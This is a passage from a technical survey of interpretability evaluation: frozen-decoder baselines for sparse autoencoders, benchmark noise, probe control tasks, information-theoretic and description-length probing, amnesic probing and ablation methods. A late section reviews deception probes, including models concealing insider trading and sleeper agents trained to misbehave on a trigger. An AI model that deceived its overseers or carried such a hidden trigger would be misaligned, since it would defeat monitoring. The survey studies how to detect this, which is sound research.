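The frozen decoder's random directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so they tended towards the directions in which those activations vary most. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, this baseline's reconstruction score dropped from 0.57 to 0.43 and its sparse probing score from 0.69 to 0.67.

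"Match" overstates the full set of results. Across both designs, all three layers and every frozen version, the trained SAE did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The headline figures also come from the layer where the sparse probing gap was small. At layer 19, the best frozen JumpReLU version scored 0.736 on sparse probing and the trained one scored 0.813.

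Three seeds are too few to show that two methods perform equally when the difference between them is not significant. The frozen decoder scored 0.692 and the trained SAE scored 0.721, a difference of 0.029 with a standard error of about 0.017, based on the spread between seeds. The data therefore fit a true difference of zero about as well as a true difference of 0.058.

### Ties that come from the measure

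Causal editing scores at the other two layers are hard to interpret. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the frozen ones between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama, one frozen decoder failed completely, explaining none of the variance and reaching a sparse probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. This is probably because the score is an average. An edit that changes nothing gets about 0 for altering the target fact and about 1 for preserving the others, so it scores about 0.5. The trained SAEs hardly beat that at these two layers, so matching them is weak evidence of what the frozen SAEs can do. Only layer 12 properly tests editing, and there the soft-frozen decoder did about as well as the trained SAE, but the fully frozen versions did not.

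Korznikov and colleagues point out a different weakness in sparse probing. The procedure searches the whole dictionary for the latent that best separates the two classes. Among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so a large random dictionary gets a respectable score. When the probe could use five latents instead of one, the trained SAEs outscored the best frozen version by 3.0% to 7.9%.

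The SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, close to the trained SAE's average of 0.90. The SAE with a frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its BatchTopK latents scoring above 0.7. The score tests only when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so its result shows that an SAE can have readable latents without freely learning its decoder directions, but not that random activation patterns are readable. The frozen encoder tests that directly. Some of its latents still looked like real concepts, but the score did separate learned from random activation patterns.

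### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder cannot represent the model's true features, because its directions have to stay close to random ones. Each direction can move only within a cone around its start. In a space of $n = 2304$ dimensions, the probability that a given feature direction lies within a cosine of $\tau = 0.8$ of a random start is at most

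$$e^{-n\tau^2/2} \approx 10^{-320}$$

Even with 73,728 latents, the chance that any of them can reach the feature is below $10^{-315}$. The researchers infer that the soft-frozen decoder scores well by combining nearly fixed random directions efficiently.

The calculation is right, but it answers a narrow question, whether a direction can get within 0.8 of the feature. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its start $s$ has the form

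$$f = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ can be any unit vector perpendicular to $s$. In 2,304 dimensions a random start is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Training can choose $u$ to point at the feature and raise that cosine to about 0.6. The direction then falls short of the feature, but it is some thirty times better aligned than chance. The soft-frozen decoder is a constrained learner, and it is the baseline behind most of the headline ties.

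Korznikov and colleagues also raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, which by the same arithmetic lowers the best possible alignment from 0.6 to about 0.31. Reconstruction fell from 0.785 to 0.691, sparse probing from 0.659 to 0.637, and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. They take the small declines in the last two scores as evidence that these scores hardly depend on learned directions. This is a better argument than the single comparison at 0.8, because it shows how the scores change as the limit on the decoder tightens.

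### Artificial data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so the researchers also built data whose features they did know. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up a few of them:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were present in each data point. In one setting all features were equally common, and in the other a few were frequent and most were rare, as seems to be the case in language models. The researchers gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real model. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

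When all features were equally common, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs explained about 67% of the variance and recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. When frequencies varied, they explained 71%. JumpReLU recovered 225 features (7%) and BatchTopK 297 (9%), almost all of them among the most frequent. Because there are far more directions than dimensions, many different combinations add up to nearly the same point, so an SAE can reconstruct the data well from directions that were not used to generate it.

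TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, was the exception among the four designs, recovering nearly all the features in one setting and 43% in the other. These results show that SAE training can find the features in such data, so an impossible task does not explain the other designs' failures. TopK also recovered the features best on a more realistic synthetic benchmark with correlated features. The February abstract reported the 9% figure for SAEs in general, but the revised abstract, which appears in the ICML 2026 listing, limits the failure to the other three designs.

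At layer 12 of Gemma, TopK's frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on artificial data was a product of the simplified setup. But the four measures may be unable to detect whether an SAE has found the true features, in which case a design that finds them would still score about the same as its frozen versions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because Gemma's true features are unknown.

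In February the researchers wrote that SAEs in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised paper describes the findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. The evidence supports this more cautious conclusion better.

### How large a gap has to be

Whether 0.87 and 0.90 differ in any way that matters depends on how much the score moves when nothing important has changed. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this for an SAE on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents. He ran each evaluation five times on the identical SAE with different random seeds and computed the smallest gap between two single runs that chance would rarely produce:

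$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs. The threshold came to 0.016 for automated interpretability, 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent and 0.004 for causal editing. By this standard the interpretability gap of 0.02 to 0.03 is small but probably real, and the sparse probing gap of 0.029 is within the noise of a single run.

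These thresholds cover only the randomness of the evaluation, and training adds more. In the causal editing results of Korznikov and colleagues, the trained BatchTopK SAE had a standard deviation of 0.049 across seeds, much larger than the soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.008. Chanin also trained four similar SAE variants with three seeds each, and a different variant scored best with each seed on sparse probing with one latent.

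For automated interpretability, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined the scoring procedure itself in July 2026. They took about 250 latents from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one thing at a time: the text they drew passages from, the random sample of passages, the language model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of a description with the same meaning. They then asked how far each latent kept its score, using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

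$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator of the ICC is the variance between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score across repeated runs. If these variances are 0.004 and 0.016, the ICC is 0.2, so a fifth of the variation in scores reflects differences between latents.

The study covered four scores. In simulation, a language model predicts how strongly the latent responds. In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the latent, which is close to the test Korznikov and colleagues used. Fuzzing is the test with marked tokens Heap and colleagues used. Purity measures whether strong activations occur only with the described concept. Each table cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

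| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

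Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor, following a guideline from medical research. Every score's ICC was below 0.5 on both models when the text or the sample of passages changed. One latent received almost the same description from five different samples, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Some of the effect of changing the text may be legitimate, since a latent for programming terms should score lower on Wikipedia. However, scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text, which specialisation does not explain well.

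The researchers used these results to build a stability check to run before comparing SAEs. It involves repeating the scoring several times while varying one factor, by default the sample of passages, which takes the least compute to vary. The mean ICC should be at least 0.5, and the lists of top-scoring latents from different runs should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. The overlap requirement is lenient. With 250 latents and lists of ten, two random lists share 0.4 latents on average, so an average overlap of about 0.8 latents would meet it. The researchers describe passing the check as a minimum condition that doesn't establish that a score measures interpretability.

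A low ICC is a problem mainly for claims about particular latents, because errors on individual latents partly cancel in an average. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across five samples of passages, but it ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across sources of text, a difference about as large as the gap between the trained and soft-frozen SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues used the same scoring procedure for every version, so most of this variation should cancel in their comparison, though not when a reader compares scores from two papers. They also tested each description on 100 passages in detection, compared with only about 20 for Van der Ben and colleagues, so the individual scores in the frozen SAE experiment are probably less noisy.

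### What a tie on average means for a single latent

The interpretability scores are averages over 200 of the 73,728 latents. A trained SAE could tie with a frozen one on that average and still contain latents that track a concept the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues object that researchers label and steer individual latents, so defending the dictionary as a whole would not justify the usual applications. This is a fair objection to trusting a latent because its SAE scores well on average, but a given latent, checked on its own, may still correspond to something in the model.

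One way to check a latent is to retrain the SAE from a different random seed and see whether the latent reappears. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of latents had a match in a second SAE when the dictionary had 512 entries, but only 55% did with 32,768. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 got high detection scores, but their latents did not reappear across seeds. Checking for reappearance therefore revealed a difference that the score missed. Reappearance is still indirect evidence, since two SAEs could learn the same convenient direction without the model using it.

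*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effect of ablating a latent in a vision-model SAE carries over to its match in another SAE. Depending on the setting, 54, 230 or 356 of 512 matched pairs passed, while none of 4,608 randomly re-paired latents did. This control shows that the matching matters, but the paper notes that it "isolates no effect of decoder learning", which is the effect a frozen decoder would isolate.

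### Whether later papers use the baselines

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train all three frozen versions on the same data, evaluate them on the same measures, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each measure rather than a single pass-or-fail result. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one high-end GPU, so the three frozen versions add about 36 hours per design, or 108 hours with three seeds. This is little compute compared with many language model experiments, but it quadruples the training time for a single SAE.

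Adoption of the frozen baselines looks slow. Chanin's audit uses SAEs with random weights and SAEs with shuffled decoder directions as its controls. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares trained and random language models. Van der Ben and colleagues cite the frozen baselines, but their experiments compare scoring procedures and three ordinary SAE designs. As of autumn 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the frozen baselines or a detailed rebuttal. The frozen-baseline paper is less than a year old, so this is weak evidence either way.

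## Control tasks for probes

Unlike a saliency map or an SAE, a probe learns from labelled examples of the property it is meant to find. From about 2016, researchers trained probes on the activations of language models and found that the probes could predict parts of speech, grammatical relations and many other properties. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, probes correctly predicted the part of speech of about 97% of words. Many people took such results as proof that the model represents grammar, but a strong probe with enough labelled examples can learn the grammar by itself.

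Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything about a sentence, a flexible enough probe can learn from them any task it could have learned from the sentence. In a blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt compares this to a camera, which nobody claims has learned to classify images just because a network trained on its photographs can do so.

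In 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes on layers with random weights reached almost the same part-of-speech accuracy as probes on trained layers. Hewitt and Liang later changed the labels instead of the model, to find out how much a probe can achieve on its own.

### How a control task works

The construction relies on the difference between a word type, such as "ran" as a dictionary entry, and a word token, which is one occurrence of "ran" in a text. The original task has 45 part-of-speech tags. For every word type $v$ in the vocabulary, the researcher draws one of the 45 labels at random and calls it $C(v)$. Common tags get drawn more often, so the random labels are about as frequent as the real ones. Every token then receives the label of its type:

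$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = (C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T))$$

In Hewitt and Liang's illustration, "the" and "ran" are both randomly assigned label 10, "cat" is assigned 37 and "dog" is assigned 15. The correct labels are therefore 10, 37, 10 for "The cat ran" and 10, 15, 10 for "The dog ran", regardless of the words' meaning or context.

The researcher trains a new probe of the same design on these labels and tests it on new sentences. The language model cannot have learned the labels, because they are random. The probe can still learn them by recognising each word from its activations and memorising the label that goes with it. It can do this only for words in its training data, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of test words that it has seen before, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is then the difference between the two accuracies:

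$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

In a hypothetical example, two probes label the same 1,000 test words. Probe A gets 950 right on the real task and 600 on the control task, so its selectivity is 35 percentage points. Probe B gets 960 and 900, so its selectivity is 6 points. Probe B is more accurate but less selective, and its ten extra correct answers could easily come from memorising which words are usually nouns. This makes it the worse tool for learning about the model.

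Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe memorised the real task. Probe B could have memorised labels for 90% of the words, but it may still have relied on grammatical information in the activations. The control task measures what a probe can memorise, which limits how much we can infer from its accuracy.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes, which apply a single weighted sum to the activations, with multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units by default. The table gives percentages for part-of-speech tagging from ELMo's first layer.

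| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, 10-number bottleneck | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

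All seven probes score within half a point of one another on the real task, but their selectivity ranges from 4.1 to 33.0. Even the linear probe memorised random labels well enough to get 71% right.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, was the most popular way to limit probe complexity, but it did not improve the selectivity of the multilayer probes on this task. Stopping training early also had little effect. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units, penalising large weights and training on 1% or 10% of the sentences all increased selectivity, though only for some settings.

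The second task was to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. Its control task randomly assigns each word type to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. The simpler bilinear probe, which multiplies the activations of two words through one weight matrix, scored 89.0% and 82.4%. Dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, while the weight penalty that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand raised it only to 7.9. Their conclusion that hand-picked settings always beat dropout is therefore too strong.

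Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to reconsider a claim about ELMo. Several papers had found that probes tag parts of speech better from its first layer than from its second, and a natural reading is that the first layer represents parts of speech better. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% on the first layer to 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggested that a probe can more easily recognise individual words in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and use them as a shortcut.

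Selectivity also changes the comparison with an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1% on the untrained network's activations and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the second layer. The accuracies alone suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. But word identity was harder to extract from that layer, so the probe probably relied on something else there. According to the blog post, this reopens the question without settling it. The pattern is also less uniform than the paper claims, because the bilinear probe was slightly less selective on the second layer than on the first (6.2 against 6.7).

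### Whether a probe should be simple

Selectivity favours simple probes, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that this preference needs a defence. They started from the usual description of probing as a way to find out how much information the activations $R$ contain about a property $T$. Information theory has a standard measure of that, the mutual information:

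$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, but any probe $q$ gives an estimate $H_q(T \mid R)$ that is never too low, so

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A better probe leaves less uncertainty and brings the estimate closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also don't need to choose between saying that the activations encode grammar and saying that the probe learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the activations.

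Pimentel and colleagues then extended the argument in a way that undermines their own measure as much as the control task. Two different sentences practically never produce identical activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from the activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. With a perfect probe, the measurement would describe English rather than the model.

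They also criticised the control task as unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in a control task. The best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table that returns the label it saw for a word in training and guesses the most common label for words it hasn't seen. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

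An alternative to control tasks compares a model's activations with a version stripped of context. It replaces each word's activations with a fixed vector for that word type and measures how much information is lost. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations left 0.23 bits, and fixed word vectors from fastText, a simpler tool, left 0.39. The gain from context was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT gave more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For labels of grammatical relations it did so in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

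In the other six languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was zero or negative. The true gain cannot be negative, because discarding context cannot add information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to training the probes on limited data. Their theory concerns ideal probes, and real probes fall short of the ideal by different amounts on different inputs. They accept that Hewitt and Liang may instead have wanted to measure how easily a probe can extract the information, and they call for a precise definition of ease of extraction.

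The two sides disagree most clearly over one example. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the multilayer probe often mislabelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as the company name "Dataproducts", as plurals. They suspected that it was combining separate cues, the ending and the capital letter, into a distinction of its own. Pimentel and colleagues took the mistake as a reason to use a better probe. That is the right response if the aim is to measure all available information, but a probe that builds its own distinctions, however accurate, is a problem if the aim is to learn how the model organises that information.

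Later work moved towards measuring how easily a probe can extract information. *Pareto Probing* (2020) treats a probe's accuracy and complexity as a trade-off, so a researcher reports the best accuracy at each level of complexity. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measures how much a probe can learn from a limited amount of data. Its estimate is zero with no data and approaches the mutual information as the data grow, at which point it is no longer very informative about the activations.

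### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed the most developed alternative. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each label takes $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, sending that label takes about 0.015 bits. But the receiver needs the probe too, so a complicated probe makes the message longer.

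One of their two methods, the online code, avoids sending the probe. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression, and both sides train the same probe on them. The sender uses this probe to compress the next block, after which both sides train again on everything sent so far, and so on up to the full dataset:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

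Here $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that learns a simple rule from a few examples compresses nearly all of the data well, whereas one that has to memorise thousands of words compresses well only near the end, so its total code length is long.

Voita and Titov tested their measure on Hewitt and Liang's control task, using the two-layer probe that had shown low selectivity. The table gives accuracy in percent and online code length in kilobits, first for real parts of speech and then for random labels.

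| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random | Code length, real / random |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took almost twice as many bits to encode. The researchers repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but code length was never shorter for the random labels. Code length also gave a consistent order for ELMo's layers, whereas the accuracy ranking of the two upper layers changed with the random seed.

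The second method, the variational code, sends the probe explicitly and prunes units the probe does not need. It produced small probes for real tags without anyone choosing their size. For the first layer, the pruned probe kept 55 and 35 units in its later stages for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random ones.

This is good evidence that code length separates regularity from memorisation without a search for the right probe. Voita and Titov also ran the random-model check on seven language tasks, keeping ELMo's embeddings and randomising the layers above, and the trained model nearly always gave shorter codes. The exception was ELMo's second layer on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational and online codes usually agree, but here the variational code was longer for the trained model than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3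 kilobits), while the online code was shorter (55 against 65).

### Whether the model uses the information

Even a selective probe with a short code doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for use by deleting the information and measuring the effect on the model's predictions.

They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and took the direction $w$ that it relies on. They then removed the component of the activations along that direction:

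$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so they trained one and removed its direction too. They repeated this until no linear probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than one point. Finally, they passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

Deleting directions does damage regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues ran a control that removed the same number of random directions. The table shows how accurately BERT predicts a word that is visible in its input. Its accuracy was 94% before any directions were removed.

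| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
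| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing the part-of-speech information mostly hurt predictions of small grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, and in some sentences BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" instead of "and", "of" and "a".

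Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance for prediction, but this is weak evidence because they compared only six properties. The phrase boundary result is stronger evidence, but it comes from editing only BERT's final layer. When the researchers removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers, BERT got worse at predicting hidden words. BERT seems to use the information in those layers and leave traces of it in the final one.

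The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. That leaves almost nothing, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. A second control gave the model the correct labels back and retrained the part that predicts words. Accuracy recovered almost fully for most properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the deletion had removed other information as well. The method can also delete too little, because it removes only what linear probes can find, and later layers sometimes recovered the property. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged predictions don't prove the information is unused, because a second copy may exist elsewhere in the model.

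Causal probing edits activations along directions that a probe has found, to see whether the output changes. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) evaluates these edits on two criteria. An edit is complete if it fully removes or changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone (Hewitt and Liang use "selective" differently). All the leading methods tested had a tradeoff between the two. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that a more powerful edit can cause more collateral damage, so the researcher can't tell whether the property or the damage changed the output.

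Edits that change a property to another value, for example from singular to plural, were more complete and more reliable than edits that erase it, even when the two methods were otherwise almost identical. The more reliable edits also had more consistent effects on the model's behaviour. So a negative result from an erasing method such as amnesic probing is weaker evidence than one from an edit whose completeness is known. Ablation in general involves the same choice between erasing and replacing.

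### Probes for truth

Grammar has an answer key, but nobody can label what a language model takes to be true. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find it without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". It then looks for a probe $p$ whose outputs behave like probabilities of truth, by minimising

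$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, CCS was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

CCS never sees a label, so it cannot memorise labels, and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks have nothing to test. But properties other than truth can also satisfy its formula. If a probe outputs 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version whenever the question mentions an animal, and the reverse whenever it doesn't, both terms of the formula are exactly zero. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that this works for any yes-or-no property of the questions. When they added one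 of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each prompt, probes often learned to tell the words apart instead of true from false. Probes could also pick up a character's opinion when the prompt included one.

Other critiques from 2023 used different checks. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that truth probes, including ones trained with labels, failed to generalise in basic ways, for example to negated statements. Fabien Roger found that CCS beat random directions, though not by a wide margin. These critics objected that a probe can find a real pattern in the activations that merely correlates with truth in the data at hand. None of them claimed that the probes were memorising.

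### Controls for deception probes

Researchers building deception and safety probes have mostly followed these critics. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, then tested them in different situations, such as a model concealing insider trading. AUROC on these tests was between 0.96 and 0.999. They also measured false alarms on ordinary conversations and compared the probes with GPT-4o reading only the text. They still considered the probes insufficient as a robust defence.

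*Caught in the Act* (2025) trains linear deception probes on six models and prompts GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to judge the same arguments from the text, mainly to compare performance and cost. To check that the probes detect deception and not something correlated with it, the paper repeats the removal procedure from amnesic probing to count the directions that carry the signal, and uses gradient saliency to see which information contributes to the probes' predictions. Neither check fully rules out a correlated feature. If deceptive arguments are longer or more emphatic, for example, those differences can also occupy many directions, and the count doesn't show which directions are about deception. Saliency could expose an obvious cue such as a single word, but it has the limits that the randomised-model tests revealed.

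Random directions are a useful control for a probe that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 to catch sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger such as a particular year. They took the average activation over prompts in which the model says it is doing something dangerous, subtracted the average over prompts in which it denies this, and scored new inputs by their position along the resulting direction. Barez and colleagues report that the probe reached an AUROC above 99%, although the prompts used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues explained that triggered inputs lie so far from the others that many different directions separate them. The probe therefore detects triggered inputs in these models, but its success is poor evidence that the direction represents "danger".

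Text-only baselines address Pimentel and colleagues' point that activations hold no more information than the input. If a reader of the text detects lies as well as the probe does, the activations have added nothing of practical value. The same problem arises with activation verbalisers, which are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Barez and colleagues cite recent studies in which verbalisers often seem to reconstruct the original input and infer the answer from that. Researchers introduced control tasks because a powerful probe can work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations, and a verbaliser is a very powerful probe.

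### What remains of the original design

Barez and colleagues still put control-task baselines first in their list of standards for probing, but they describe a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs" and omit the rule that every occurrence of a word gets the same label. The test depends on this rule. If each input is a different sentence with its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new sentences, so weak and strong probes both score near 50% on two equally common labels. Selectivity is then accuracy minus about 50 points and adds no information.

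Hewitt and Liang's control tasks suit tasks in which the same units, such as words, appear in both training and testing. There, they show when a probe's high accuracy could come from memorising words, though code length now does this with less tuning. They don't detect a probe that relies on a correlated feature. These limits help explain why random directions, text baselines and shifted test data have largely replaced them in work on truth and deception.

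The design could still be adapted to deception probes. Their datasets often contain many responses to each of a limited number of scenarios, and some scenarios produce mostly lies. A researcher could give every scenario a random label, train a probe to predict the labels, and test it on new responses to the same scenarios. A high score would mean that the probe can recognise scenarios and might be doing so when it seems to detect lies. A shifted test set, made up of scenarios that never appeared in training, is a more direct check for this kind of memorising because recognising the training scenarios can't help the probe there.

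## Comparing kinds of ablation

In amnesic probing, removing random directions sometimes did nearly as much damage as removing meaningful ones. Every ablation has some version of this problem, because later layers respond to the replacement values as well as to the loss of the original ones. By 2024, researchers had found that several well-known circuits scored very differently when the replacement changed. Researchers have since been expected to report exactly which ablation produced a result, try more than one, and compare a circuit with random circuits.

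### What replaces the activations

The table lists the common choices for a component whose activations on input $x$ are $h(x)$.

| Kind | Replacement | What the replacement preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | The average of $h$ over the task's inputs | Whatever is the same for every input |
| Resample ablation | $h(x')$ for a random other input $x'$ | The same, plus details of the wrong input |
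| Counterfactual patching | $h(x')$ for an $x'$ chosen to match $x$ except in one respect | Everything $x$ and $x'$ share |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does least damage | Whatever a constant can carry |

Resample ablation and counterfactual patching are both forms of activation patching. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last kind. They look for the constant

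$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow a]}),\, f(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original output. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

They distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the input that later layers need, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion reflects how important the component is. Spoofing can occur in a resample ablation, for example, when one component indicates that the sentence is about John while all the others indicate Mary, a combination that may never have occurred in training.

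Zero, mean and resample ablation all use a replacement that doesn't depend on $x$, so they delete the same information. Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation does no more damage than any such method. A random replacement does the average of the damage done by many constants, and this average cannot be lower than the damage done by the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. Any extra damage from the other methods must therefore come from spoofing.

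That extra damage is large. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads (components that move information between words) and the other main blocks of GPT-2 small, an early language model. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The kinds of ablation also gave different rankings of the components. The rank correlation with counterfactual patching was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

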